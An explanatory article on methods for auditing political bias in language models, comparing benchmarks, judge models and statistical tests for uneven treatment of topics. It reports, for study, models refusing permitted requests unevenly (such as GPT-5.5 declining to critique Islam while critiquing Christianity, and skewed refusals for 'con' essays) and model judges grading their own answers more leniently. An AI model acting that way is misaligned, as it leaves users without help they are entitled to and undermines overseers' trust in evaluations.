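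On 20 issues, the researchers compared the models with Democratic and Republican visitors to iSideWith, a website where people vote on political questions. They scored each group from −1 (everyone opposed) to +1 (everyone in favor), and scored the models' texts the same way. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the issues, and their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans.

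On ten issues, the models were also more extreme than either party's voters. On the death penalty, for example, Democrats scored −0.04 and the models about −0.5. This comparison exaggerates how extreme the models are, because a party's score averages voters who disagree with each other. A single voter who mildly opposes the death penalty would score −1, as would a model that criticized it mildly in every text.

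OpenAI also looks at what models write when users don't request a one-sided essay, but it varies how slanted the question is. Each of 100 topics has five questions: a neutral one, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one and an emotionally charged one from each side. GPT-5 grades the answers for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
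- emphasizing one side when the user didn't ask for one
- refusing without a valid reason

The final score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Nearly all the bias appeared on the charged questions, and charged liberal questions raised the score more than charged conservative ones.

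That difference could mean that the models join in more readily with an angry liberal than with an angry conservative, but because the questions aren't matched, it could also mean that the liberal questions are more provocative. In the charged questions on immigration, the liberal calls border enforcement racist and says that children are dying, while the conservative says that the country is being invaded and proposes using the military. With one question per slant on each topic, an auditor also can't separate a lean on that topic (δ_mt) from the effect of a question's wording (η_mtk).

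OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. It acknowledges that the figure is low partly because few queries are politically slanted. If one query in 1,000 were slanted, up to 10% of the answers to those queries could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

### Asking for each side in turn

The positive and negative framings in IssueBench work as matched requests. GPT-4o-mini usually wrote what the prompt asked for. It was consistently positive on 167 of the 212 positively framed issues and consistently negative on 197 of the negatively framed ones. The higher negative count doesn't show a general preference for criticism, because the positive requests include ones for texts about domestic violence being good.

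On issues where GPT-4o-mini more often wrote purely positive texts under the neutral framing, it less often wrote purely negative ones on request (a correlation of −0.65 across issues). An auditor could therefore use neutral requests to find topics to examine more closely. However, the correlation includes the uncontroversial issues, so it may be weaker among contested ones.

Anthropic's audit used only matched requests, with 1,350 pairs on 150 mostly American topics. The nine task types include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and analyses of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair were comparable in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The share of even-handed pairs was 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick.

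One-sided refusals can't explain all of Llama 4's failures. It refused 9% of requests, so refusals affected at most 18% of pairs, even if each one was in a different pair. At least another 16% of pairs must have failed for other reasons, such as a less detailed essay on one side. Llama 4's score is also the least certain, because Anthropic found the largest gap between Claude and GPT-5 as judges on this model.

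Anthropic's post doesn't break down the results by topic or side, so a reader can't tell which topics Llama 4 failed on or which side the failures favored. The audit also has too few prompt pairs to rule out frequent failures on any single topic. It averages nine pairs per topic, and if a model passed all nine, its true failure rate on that topic could still be as high as 28% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). But the prompts are public, so an auditor could add templates on any topic that looks suspicious.

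### The same models at 90% and 40%

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores on these pairs and introduces another benchmark, Polarized Contrastive Pairs. The benchmark pairs 50 subjects that the paper associates with the left with 50 that it associates with the right, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights. Both requests in a pair ask for the same thing, for instance an argument that Obama is bad and an argument that Reagan is bad. Combining the 50 pairs of subjects with four evaluations (good, bad, right and wrong) and five templates gives 1,000 pairs of requests per model.

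A judge, GPT-5.5, compares the two answers and scores them 0 for no bias, 1 for slight bias or 2 for frequent or overt bias. It works from a list of 38 techniques, including loaded words, selective caveats and an uneven ratio of good points to bad. Phan and colleagues average the scores and convert them to a percentage that they call Sentiment Consistency, where higher is better. They also ran five of the models on Anthropic's pairs:

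| Model | Even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs | Sentiment Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% |

Among the leading models, Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest Sentiment Consistency, at 47.4%. On Anthropic's pairs, Grok 4.3 scored far below the 96% that Anthropic reported for Grok 4 in November 2025. Some of that gap could come from the setup, because Anthropic used a different judge and gave Grok 4 its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5, a still newer model, performs similarly to its earlier models on bias and integrity.

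The two columns rank the models in almost the same order, so the measures are probably related. Several factors likely explain why the levels are so different.

First, the judges apply different criteria. Anthropic's judge checks whether the model helped with both requests or declined both, taking the quality of the answers into account, and its instructions allow the content to differ. The other judge checks for any asymmetry in rhetoric. Two essays with equally good evidence might pass the first test and fail the second because one uses harsher adjectives.

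A pair with slight bias appears to earn half credit for Sentiment Consistency, so two models that would seem very different to users could both score 40%. One could show slight bias in 80% of pairs and clear bias in the other 20%, while the other could show no bias in 40% of pairs and clear bias in the rest.

Anthropic's paired requests usually concern two positions on one policy, whereas essays on Obama and Reagan have to use different facts. The judge can therefore find more differences between the essays, some of which may be legitimate.

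Finally, scores can depend heavily on the prompt template. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71.0% when the prompt began "Argue that" and 18.0% when it began "Tell me how", while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.0% and 44.8%, respectively. Grok would therefore look much better than Claude on a benchmark made only of "Argue that" requests, and much worse on one made only of "Tell me how" requests.

Applying both judges to both sets of answers could show which of these reasons matters most. It would also help to know what score a fair pair of essays would get. Phan and colleagues trained a small model specifically to be consistent, and it still reached only 61.5%. In OpenAI's audit, even the reference answers written to illustrate objectivity did not get a perfect score. A Sentiment Consistency of 40% is therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging how biased any one of them is.

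For the benchmark's second measure, Helpfulness Consistency, a judge scores each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful, and the researchers average the scores. This average doesn't measure consistency, because a model that always helps the left and never helps the right would get the same 50% as a model that is partially helpful to everyone.

The helpfulness measure is still useful because an evasive model can do well on Sentiment Consistency. Of the six Claude models tested, the oldest, Claude 3 Opus, had the highest Sentiment Consistency (48.6%) and the lowest helpfulness (24.4%). Adding Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7 raised its Sentiment Consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%. An audit that leaves out the system prompt may therefore misjudge what people see in the app.

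### Which topics come out uneven

*Clash of Languages* gives the most detail by topic. Eleven models from nine developers wrote for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages, and Gemini 3 Flash graded 12,318 pairs of answers using Anthropic's criteria. It graded 14.5% of the pairs as uneven, with the model helping the "pro" side more in 13.4% of all pairs and the "con" side more in 1.2%.

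Between 25% and 40% of pairs were uneven on gender, immigration and climate change, compared with less than 18% on each of the other 11 topics. These ranges imply that the three topics accounted for between 37% and 59% of all uneven pairs.

Every model favored the pro side overall, but the strength of the evidence varies a lot. Aya Expanse favored the pro side in 30.2% of its pairs and the con side in 0.6%. Gemini 3 Flash, which was also the judge, favored the pro side in only four or five of about 1,120 pairs (0.4%).

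Refusals were skewed in the same direction. The models refused 554 requests for the con side and 194 for the pro side, though three models accounted for most of these. Qwen-Plus refused much less often than GPT-5.4-mini but was more one-sided, refusing 90 con and 7 pro requests, compared with 256 and 107. Refusals don't fully explain the asymmetry, because the four models that almost never refused were also less even-handed on the three worst topics. Answers for the con side also contained more hedging in all 16 languages.

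On gender, immigration and climate change, the pro side is roughly the left's side, so this looks like a shared left-wing lean, but the models might also be biased toward supporting things over opposing them. The other 11 topics provide some evidence of this bias. They include nationalism, the military and crime, where the pro side is not the left's, and their pairs were uneven about 8% to 12% of the time on average, mostly in favor of the pro side.

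An auditor can separate a political lean from a general preference for the pro side with the arithmetic that survey researchers use for reverse-keyed questions. Suppose a model favors the pro side by 25 percentage points on topics where the left is pro, and by 7 points on topics where the right is pro. Half the difference, 9 points, estimates the lean toward the left, and half the sum, 16 points, estimates the general preference for the pro side. This works only if the two sets of topics are otherwise comparable.

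Only one of the templates' five sentence frames uses the position that the researchers chose for each topic, such as "environmental policies" for climate change. The other four ask the model to support or oppose the topic itself or its policies, so some prompts ask for a report "opposing climate change". A model could reasonably respond with an article about how to fight climate change, which is the opposite of what the researchers meant by the con side. For gender, the same frame asks for a report opposing gender equality, which is much harder to defend than opposing a particular gender policy.

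Some of the asymmetry on these topics may therefore come from the prompts rather than the model. The researchers also drew the prompts for each side separately. Unless they matched the prompts afterwards, a graded pair could consist of a news article for one side and a summary for the other.

### How much depends on the prompt

The same study measures what models write when the prompt requests neither side. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages for the position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. The researchers converted the passages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content. They fitted a classifier to distinguish the model's own "for" passages from its "against" passages, then used it to score the neutral ones. The average score, called the neutral point, shows where the model's neutral writing falls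 between its own versions of the two sides.

They then split the variance of these scores into components, much as an item bias analysis would:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Passages on the same topic by one model in one language | 88.0% |
| Language and topic in combination | 6.4% |
| Topic | 3.1% |
| Model, language and topic in combination | 1.1% |
| Language | 1.0% |
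| Model and language in combination | 0.3% |
| Model and topic in combination | 0.06% |
| Model | 0.04% |

The researchers attribute the 88% to prompt formulation, because each of the ten passages answered a different prompt. Most of it does not come from randomness in how models choose words. When five of the models wrote the neutral passages again with that randomness turned off, the share was 86.8%, compared with 87.3% before.

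"Formulation" here includes both a prompt's wording and the aspect of the topic it specifies, and an article on immigration and security should differ from one on immigration and the labor market. Aspect, sentence frame and the word for "about" together explain only 6.0% of the variation between passages. At most 45.3% of that variation comes from prompts that affect all the models in the same way. The rest probably includes differences in how models react to the same prompt and errors by a classifier that learned each pair of sides from only 20 passages. The 88% is therefore an upper limit on the effect of wording, and it applies to neutral passages, not to the pairs that the judge graded.

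Still, one article is poor evidence of a model's stance. The components in the table imply a reliability of about 0.58 for the average of ten passages from a given model, language and topic. Reaching 0.9 would take about 66 different prompts.

Language matters mainly in combination with topic. Averaged over the models, neutral writing about democracy was much closer to the "for" side in Arabic than in Japanese, but no language was consistently closer to one side. The pattern was similar across models, and the average of ten models predicted the eleventh with a mean correlation of 0.61.

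However, all the models received the same translations, so a badly translated word would affect all of them. An automated check flagged 29 of the 225 translated words that specified the requested stance as possibly having the wrong polarity. Since even translated arithmetic problems often show DIF, a difference between languages on one topic is weak evidence about what a model learned from Arabic or Japanese texts.

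### Separating topics from templates

An auditor who has the individual grades can reanalyze them to separate an uneven topic from a faulty template. The auditor makes a table with one row per answer, giving the topic, the template, the side and whether the answer met the standard, then fits a logistic regression with terms for topic, template and side, plus two interactions. The topic-by-side term shows how far the gap between the sides on one topic departs from the average gap. The template-by-side term does the same for one template.

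If the judge compares two answers directly, as in the even-handedness audits, the auditor can code each pair as +1 if the model helped the pro side more, −1 if it helped the con side more and 0 if it helped both equally, and then estimate the effects of topic and template on that number. The two requests in each pair must use the same template. Otherwise, the auditor can't separate a template's effect on the gap from differences between templates.

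Here is an invented example for one model, with the gaps in log odds:

| Topic | News article | Report | Summary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Climate change | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Renewable energy | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The averages alone make climate change look three times as uneven as renewable energy. To check this, the auditor predicts each cell by adding its topic average to its template average and subtracting the overall average. For reports on climate change, the prediction is 0.9 + 1.6 − 0.9 = 1.6, but the actual gap is 2.4. This 0.8 discrepancy is the largest in the table, so the auditor would read the prompt and find that it asks for a report opposing climate change.

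Without the report template, climate change and renewable energy both average 0.15, while immigration still averages 1.35, so only immigration looks like a candidate for a topic-specific lean. Reports also produce a larger gap than news articles on every topic, which suggests that the report template has a smaller effect across all topics as well.

The auditor needs enough templates for a faulty one to stand out. *Clash of Languages* has five frames and about 176 graded pairs per topic and frame across all models and languages, which is probably enough to find a large fault. IssueBench is better for this purpose because every issue appears in the same 1,000 templates. The auditor could treat those templates as random effects and estimate how much each issue's gap would vary with a new set.

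Polarized Contrastive Pairs would also allow this analysis, because every pair of subjects appears in every template and the judge records which side any bias favors. Sentiment Consistency doesn't account for that direction, so an auditor would have to use the individual judgments to give each pair a signed score, such as +2 for clear bias toward the left and −1 for slight bias toward the right. The template-by-side term could then show whether "Don't hold back!" makes models harsher on everyone or mainly on the right.

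### Why comparing models would miss the asymmetry

A DIF test between models would probably not flag gender, immigration or climate change in these data. It checks whether one model's gap on a topic is unusual, given that model's overall gap and the other models' gaps on the same topic. Aya Expanse is uneven far more often than Gemini 3 Flash, but the test counts that as impact. That leaves differences in which topics the models handle worst, and those topics are mostly the same across models, with all 11 least even-handed on the same three.

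The neutral passages suggest that such a test would have little variance to analyze. In those passages, the interaction between model and topic explains only 0.06% of the variance, compared with 3.1% for topic alone. π_t, the term for unequal requests, would again absorb any gap that all the models share.

On IssueBench's neutrally framed issues, the models differed most about China's internet restrictions and political system. The Chinese model Qwen was often neutral about the restrictions and usually positive about the political system, while the other models were more negative. A DIF test would flag these two issues but not gender-inclusive language, which the models consistently supported.

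Röttger and colleagues call the models strikingly similar because the average divergence between any two of them was at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences look small on that scale. If one model wrote positively about an issue in 50% of its texts and another in 66%, and the rest were neutral, the divergence would be about 0.02. A DIF test with a large enough sample could detect a gap of that size, so there may be more differences between the models than their summary suggests. But these would be differences around a shared stance, which the test would not measure.

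An auditor can investigate a shared asymmetry by checking whether it appears with different kinds of request. Gender is the best-supported case. Models in 2024 wrote positively about gender-inclusive language when the request didn't specify a side, and different models in 2026 argued more readily for gender policies than against them. The neutral requests don't depend on whether one side is harder to argue, so unequal difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the two results together. Both audits may still have picked issues on which the models' training texts contain much better arguments for one side. Climate change also appears in both audits, but the evidence on that topic is more lopsided and some of the prompts were faulty.

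### Are the two requests equivalent?

Asking about two different subjects is a fair test only if an impartial writer would find both requests equally easy. Phan and colleagues open their paper with an example that shows how hard this is to judge. When asked the same critical question about Christianity and Islam, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm for Christianity, including the concealment of sexual abuse. For Islam, it began, "I can't help with a blanket attack on Islam or any religion," then offered a shorter critique that mostly blamed governments, extremists and patriarchal interpretations.

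The model clearly didn't apply its stated rule to both religions, so someone who asks about both gets unequal treatment whatever the cause. It is less clear whether this reflects a political lean. Muslims are a small minority in the United States, and developers may train models to be careful about attacks on minorities. An auditor could test this explanation by adding Mormonism, a minority religion whose American members mostly vote Republican. Minority status is the better explanation if the model protects Mormonism as much as Islam, while a partisan lean becomes more plausible if it criticizes Mormonism as freely as Christianity in general.

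"Socialism" can mean the Soviet planned economy or the Swedish welfare state, while "capitalism" describes nearly every rich country today. An essay on how bad socialism is and one on how bad capitalism is may therefore also differ because of which meaning the model used. People disagree about which famines, wars and gains in living standards to attribute to each system, so an auditor has no neutral list of facts to check the essays against.

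Some of the other pairs are harder to defend. The benchmark matches Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist, and criticizing both equally harshly would arguably be less fair than treating them differently. It also matches systemic racism with rugged individualism. The left uses the term "systemic racism" for something it opposes, but under the judge's instructions, defending the left-coded subject counts as bias toward the left. A model that condemned systemic racism and praised rugged individualism would therefore appear to favor the right on both. Pairs such as empathy and logic, or Whole Foods and Cracker Barrel, are more cultural stereotypes than political positions.

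Because the benchmark requests both praise and criticism, an auditor can remove differences in how well a model handles each topic overall. Suppose a model meets the standard on 90% of requests to praise Islam and 50% of requests to criticize it, but 90% of both kinds of request about Christianity. In log odds, the gap between praise and criticism is 2.2 for Islam and 0 for Christianity, so the asymmetry is 2.2. If the model instead met the standard on 50% of both kinds of request about Islam because it knew less about the religion, both gaps would be 0, and so would the asymmetry. The benchmark's judge sees only the two requests for praise or the two for criticism, so the auditor has to combine the results to make this comparison.

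This calculation doesn't help if one subject deserves more criticism. Asking for both sides of a single proposal, as Anthropic does, avoids comparing two people or two religions, but the evidence for the proposal may still be stronger than the evidence against it. The two designs have different weaknesses, so a lean that appears in both is more credible than a lean that appears in only one. If a model favors the left on arguments about gun control and also treats gun control groups more gently than the National Rifle Association, unequal evidence about one policy is unlikely to explain both results.

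An auditor can also check how much the disputed pairs affect the score. Democrats and Republicans could rate how fairly each pair matches its two subjects before seeing any answers. The auditor could then recalculate the score using only the pairs that both groups accept, which would serve as anchor items chosen by their content. If a model favored the left about as much on those pairs as on the full set, disputed pairs like Piker and Fuentes would not explain the result.

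## Scoring open answers: model judges and human readers

Even when an auditor pairs the requests carefully, a judge still has to score each essay, and a judge that is stricter with one side creates a gap of its own. Suppose a model writes equally good essays for and against the Affordable Care Act, but the judge accepts 80% of the essays in favor and 65% of the essays against. The audit would then find a gap of about 0.8 in log odds that comes entirely from the judge.

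The equation for the gap therefore needs two more terms:

gap = λ_m + π_t + δ_mt + γ_mk + η_mtk + ψ_j + ω_jt

Here ψ_j is judge j's lean across all topics, and ω_jt is the judge's extra lean on topic t. If one judge scores one model, ω_jt and δ_mt always appear together, so the auditor can't tell the judge's lean on healthcare from the model's. If one judge scores many models, ω_jt shifts all their healthcare gaps equally, so the auditor can't distinguish it from π_t, the inequality between the two requests. Adding judges shows how their leans differ, but doesn't reveal a lean they all share.

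### Testing judges for DIF

Psychometricians test human examiners for this problem, which they call differential rater functioning. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, ran the test on nine language models that rated social media comments for hate speech. The models answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it insults or dehumanizes its target. Sachdeva and Boudol used a many-facet Rasch model, which in slightly different notation is:

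ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − b_i − c_j − τ_k − d_jg

P_k is the probability that a rater chooses answer k, where a higher k means a more hateful rating. θ_n is how hateful comment n is, b_i is how hard it is to give a high answer to question i, τ_k is the location of the step from answer k − 1 to answer k, and c_j is rater j's general severity. The DIF term is d_jg, the extra severity that rater j applies to comments about group g. In a political audit, essays would replace the comments, the two political sides would replace the groups, and a difference in d_jg between the sides would measure the judge's lean.

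Of the 126 such terms, one for each pairing of the nine models with the 14 target groups, 82 differed significantly from zero. All nine models called comments about Muslims hateful more readily than the models' general severity predicted. Most called comments about gay people hateful less readily than predicted. The tests covered up to 5,990 comments, so some of the significant effects may be small.

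These results are relative to the human raters, because the researchers fixed θ_n and b_i at values estimated from human ratings. If those raters were too lenient with comments about Muslims, nine fair models would show the same pattern.

Judges are also sensitive to their own prompts. When the researchers reversed the order of the ten questions, GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers fell by almost half. Four of the nine models changed significantly. An auditor who rewords a judge's instructions between two rounds could therefore mistake a change in the judge for a change in the audited model.

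A simpler test is to hide the side from the judge. *Poli-Bias* removed the country names from the prompts and answers and had Claude Opus 4.5 score them again on a scale from 0 to 15. The scores barely changed, and hiding the names lowered those for countries in conflict or tension by only 0.20 points more than those for fictional countries. The audited models' gaps between contested and control pairs ranged from 0.50 to 2.11 points, so the judge's reaction to names could explain a fair part of the smallest gap but very little of the largest.

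Hiding the names works for countries because an answer can still make sense without them. It wouldn't work for an essay against abortion, because the side is clear from the argument itself.

### What agreement between judges shows

Auditors more often defend a judge by showing that other judges agree with it. Anthropic reports in its main post on the audit that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the answers they both graded, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise.

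Raw agreement can be high by chance when nearly every pair passes. If two judges each called 90% of pairs even-handed, which is about the average across the six models in Anthropic's audit, they would agree on 82% of pairs if they graded at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this and equals 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. At that 90% rate, 92% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.56, which is moderate.

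Some of the disagreement may also come from how the judges produced their grades. Anthropic took Claude's grades from the probabilities of its possible answers. Those probabilities weren't available for GPT-5, so Anthropic used GPT-5's written answers. Anthropic could not set the two judges to exactly the same threshold.

*Clash of Languages* compared three judges on 2,419 pairs. Gemini 3 Flash graded 85.9% of them as even-handed and GPT-5.4-mini graded 97.2%, with Cohere's Command-A somewhere between. The kappa for Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini was only 0.28. These figures imply that the two agreed on about 88% of pairs, compared with about 84% expected by chance.

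To check which judge was right, the researchers read 12 pairs in which Gemini had found an advantage for the "pro" side and GPT-5.4-mini had found none. They agreed with Gemini on 11. In some pairs, the tested model had listed the requested "con" arguments but then rebutted each one. GPT-5.4-mini seems to have counted any substantial text as help. This is decent evidence that GPT-5.4-mini missed real asymmetries, but the sample contained only one kind of disagreement, so it couldn't reveal cases where all the judges made the same mistake.

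Despite the difference in levels, all three judges found the asymmetry on the same topics and in the same direction, so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain it. The judges could still lean the same way, because their instructions are to rate how persuasive each answer is. If all three found arguments for restricting immigration less persuasive than equally good arguments for expanding it, their scores would be wrong in the same direction.

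A related weakness of correlations with human ratings is that they can't reveal a uniform lean, because adding one point to every judge's score would leave the correlation unchanged. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* reports a correlation of 0.63 between the average ratings of three model judges and those of three volunteers, who all rated how far left or right 100 answers leaned. These were the answers on which the judges disagreed most, so the figure probably understates the usual agreement. Along with the correlation, an auditor should report the average difference between the judges' scores and people's scores, separately for each side.

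People don't always agree closely either. On 50 pairs in *Poli-Bias*, weighted kappa was 0.75 between two human raters and 0.50 between Claude and the humans. Half of the pairs were chosen for strong disagreement. On the other half, chosen at random, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69, so Claude came fairly close to a human rater on typical pairs.

### Do judges favor their own answers?

Judges may also favor their own answers. *Clash of Languages* used three judges that had each written some of the answers, so it compared each judge's grades for its own pairs with the other two judges' average for the same pairs. Command-A graded its own pairs as even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other judges did. Gemini did so 0.45 percentage points less often, and the researchers concluded that it did not favor itself.

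This comparison doesn't adjust for how strict each judge was overall. Over all the pairs, Gemini was at least 5.6 points stricter than the average of the other two judges, but this difference almost disappeared on its own answers. Gemini may have been lenient with its own answers, or they may have been so even-handed that even a strict judge found little to mark down. Which explanation is right matters because Gemini was both the main judge and the model with the best score. For Command-A, general leniency could account for at most 5.7 of the 12.9 points, so its preference for its own answers remains after adjustment.

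A judge can also change over time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, lists "version instability" alongside severity in its full title. If a developer updates the judge between two audits, the auditor should have the new version regrade some of the old answers before comparing the results.

### Answers with a known slant

Agreement can't reveal a shared lean, so an auditor needs answers whose slant is known in advance. Khetan and Khetan (2026) tried this on a small scale in *PoliticsBench*. Their benchmark gives models 20 role-play scenarios, such as a workplace dispute over a union. Judges rate how strongly each answer shows ten traits, five liberal and five conservative, and a formula converts the ratings into a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

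The three judges were Grok 4.1 (the furthest right in early tests), GPT-4.1 mini (the furthest left) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (fairly central). Each judge scored three answers. The clearly left-leaning answer averaged +50.1, the clearly right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one +15.5. Khetan and Khetan conclude that the judges strongly penalize right-leaning answers. The penalty is a more extreme score for political lean, not a lower mark for quality.

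There was only one answer of each kind, so the right-leaning answer may have been more extreme than the left-leaning one. The balanced answer's score is more worrying, because the three judges nearly agreed on it (a standard deviation of 1.6) despite their different politics. Either the judges share a left lean, the answer was slightly left-wing, or the formula shifts scores to the left. The ten traits include "nuanced pragmatism" and "moral certainty". If the formula counts nuance as liberal and certainty as conservative, as the order of the traits suggests, any balanced answer will score left of zero even if the judge is fair.

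In the main results, seven of the eight models that Khetan and Khetan tested averaged between about +25 and +39 when measured from zero. Because of the offset, they are only 9 to 23 points to the left of the balanced answer.

A more thorough check would use many pairs of control essays. Members of both parties could first confirm that the essays in each pair are about equally strong. The judge's average gap across the pairs would then estimate ψ_j, and its gap on each topic would estimate ψ_j + ω_jt. An auditor could subtract these estimates from the audit's results, or choose a judge whose estimates are close to zero.

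### Taking an asymmetry apart

Even a fair judge can report only that two answers differ, so the auditor still has to find out why. Han (2026) proposes Symmetry Decomposition Evaluation in *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*. The method examines how a model explains situations involving two social groups, in particular which group gets the blame, whose behavior is put in context and whose complaints are treated as reasonable.

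In one prompt, Han asked the model why a woman in a workplace conflict might be judged as lacking emotional control. The model answered that observers stereotype women as too emotional. Asked the same question about a man, it answered that he might be showing strong emotions, such as raising his voice. Neither answer is hostile, but the first attributes the judgment to the observers' bias and the second to the man's own behavior.

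Han tests each situation in three forms:

| Form | What the two prompts contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | The same situation with different group labels | A Black or a white employee whom colleagues keep interrupting |
| Structural | No labels, only a description of each role | An employee whose authority colleagues often question, or one whose authority they take for granted |
| Conditional | The labels, plus explicit evidence for or against an explanation | Either employee, with the same evidence about how colleagues treat them |

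The main test uses 288 prompts per model, grouped into 32 families on subjects such as hiring, leadership and parental leave. Each family has two surface prompts, two structural prompts, two with supporting evidence, two with counter-evidence and one about the general principle.

In 12 of the 32 families for GPT-5.1 and 11 for GPT-5 mini, an apparent surface asymmetry became less stable once Han took the other forms into account. An audit that only swapped labels would have overstated those asymmetries. Han classifies the remaining families as stable, but this category includes families with little asymmetry in any form, so the counts don't show how many asymmetries persisted across forms.

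Han also checked whether the wording of the structural prompts caused the change. Asking a more direct "why" question in eight families changed the structural score in two families for GPT-5.1 and in one for GPT-5 mini. This makes wording a less likely explanation, though eight families is a small sample.

An asymmetry that persists in the structural form isn't necessarily a bias, because the two structural prompts describe different circumstances, which should get different explanations. Han therefore uses the results to identify where a difference comes from, not to judge whether the model is biased.

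Han's pairs concern social groups, but an auditor could adapt the method to political positions. For the Affordable Care Act, the surface form would name the law, the structural form would describe its provisions without naming it, and the conditional form would give the model equally strong evidence for each side. If a gap disappears when the law isn't named, it is probably a prompt artifact. If it disappears only when both sides have equal evidence, the requests were unequal (π_t). A gap that remains in all three forms is a better candidate for a lean, provided that people from both parties agree the evidence is equal.

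### How the rubric changes the result

Han scored the same GPT-5.1 answers with three rubrics. One was an older overall score, one was built from listed features such as who has agency, and one compared the two answers directly. Higher numbers mean a larger difference between the two answers:

| Rubric | Surface | Structural | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older overall score | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
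| Listed features | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Direct comparison | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Which prompt form shows the largest asymmetry depends on the rubric. With the older score, the asymmetry seems to come mainly from group labels. With the listed features, it seems to be largest when the prompt supplies evidence. Both rubrics were applied to the same answers, so an auditor who had used only one would have reported a property of the rubric as a property of GPT-5.1.

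The count of 12 families may be based on different scores from those in the table. Han counts a family only if its surface score is at least 2. Unless some scores were negative, 12 such families would bring the average over all 32 to at least 0.75, but the average under Han's main rubric (listed features) is 0.66.

In a smaller test on more controversial subjects, such as scholarships for Black students, the asymmetry could disappear depending on the rubric. For one set of GPT-5.1 answers, scoring with the listed features gave a surface score of 1.25, while the direct comparison gave zero.

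A single score can also miss a one-sided result. Han gave a model evidence that women were underrepresented and faced a higher bar in hiring. The model answered yes when asked whether a policy of seeking more women should be defended, and no when asked whether men excluded by such a policy should call it reverse discrimination. A judge that looks for differences between the answers might find few, because both support the policy. The same would happen in a political audit if a model responded to a request for a conservative essay with a second liberal one.

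People find these cases hard too. A second reader reviewed 20 of Han's cases without seeing the original assessments. The two readers broadly agreed on eight and clearly disagreed on six about whether an asymmetry existed or how strong it was. In the other six, the main finding was a pattern that a score for the difference between two answers doesn't capture, such as the shared answer on hiring.

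Narrower questions leave a judge less discretion. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested how well models explain the positions of German and Dutch parties from supplied texts. Three judges answered only yes-or-no questions, such as whether the explanation softened the party's language, and fixed rules turned the majority's answers into scores. An auditor can then test each question for DIF between parties to see which one creates a gap.

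Judges can lean the same way even on narrow questions, because they still have to decide what counts as softening. A majority vote removes an error only when most of the judges don't make it. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they always make the same errors.

### What readers perceive

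Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and showed them to 10,007 Americans, who made about 180,000 assessments of slant. Respondents, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning. One widely used model came across as left-leaning on 24 of the 30 topics.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on this research, Hall argues that contested political questions have no objectively unbiased answer, so trust depends on users' perceptions. He also objects to developers using their own models to measure bias, partly because the public is unlikely to trust the result and partly because models' ratings often differ from those of American readers.

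In a run with models available by late summer 2025, readers rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. The judges in *PoliticsBench*, however, placed it furthest right of eight models, and it was the only one with an average on the right. The two studies used different questions and probably different versions of Grok, so both results could be right. But an auditor who had only one of them could badly misjudge Grok.

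Perceived slant directly measures how an answer strikes its readers, so it depends on who they are. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats and independents did, so a panel with more Republicans would place every model further left. An auditor can treat the readers' parties as groups in a DIF test. If Republicans place every answer half a point further left than Democrats do, the parties have different midpoints. If the difference is half a point on most topics but a point and a half on immigration, the two parties are reacting differently to something in the immigration answers.

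The survey questions, such as whether the United States should abolish or retain the death penalty, didn't tell the model which side to argue. The results therefore describe its default answers, and a model that leans left by default might still write equally good essays for both sides on request. The ratings also don't show whether an answer is accurate.

The figure of 24 topics out of 30 is better evidence of a general lean than of a topic-specific one, because it doesn't compare each topic with the model's average.

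Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also found that telling models to be neutral reduced perceived slant, apparently because the models used more ambivalent language. This may be a real improvement for users, since Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when they seemed unslanted. But a model that hedged in every answer would also seem less slanted.

### Whether one side changes more minds

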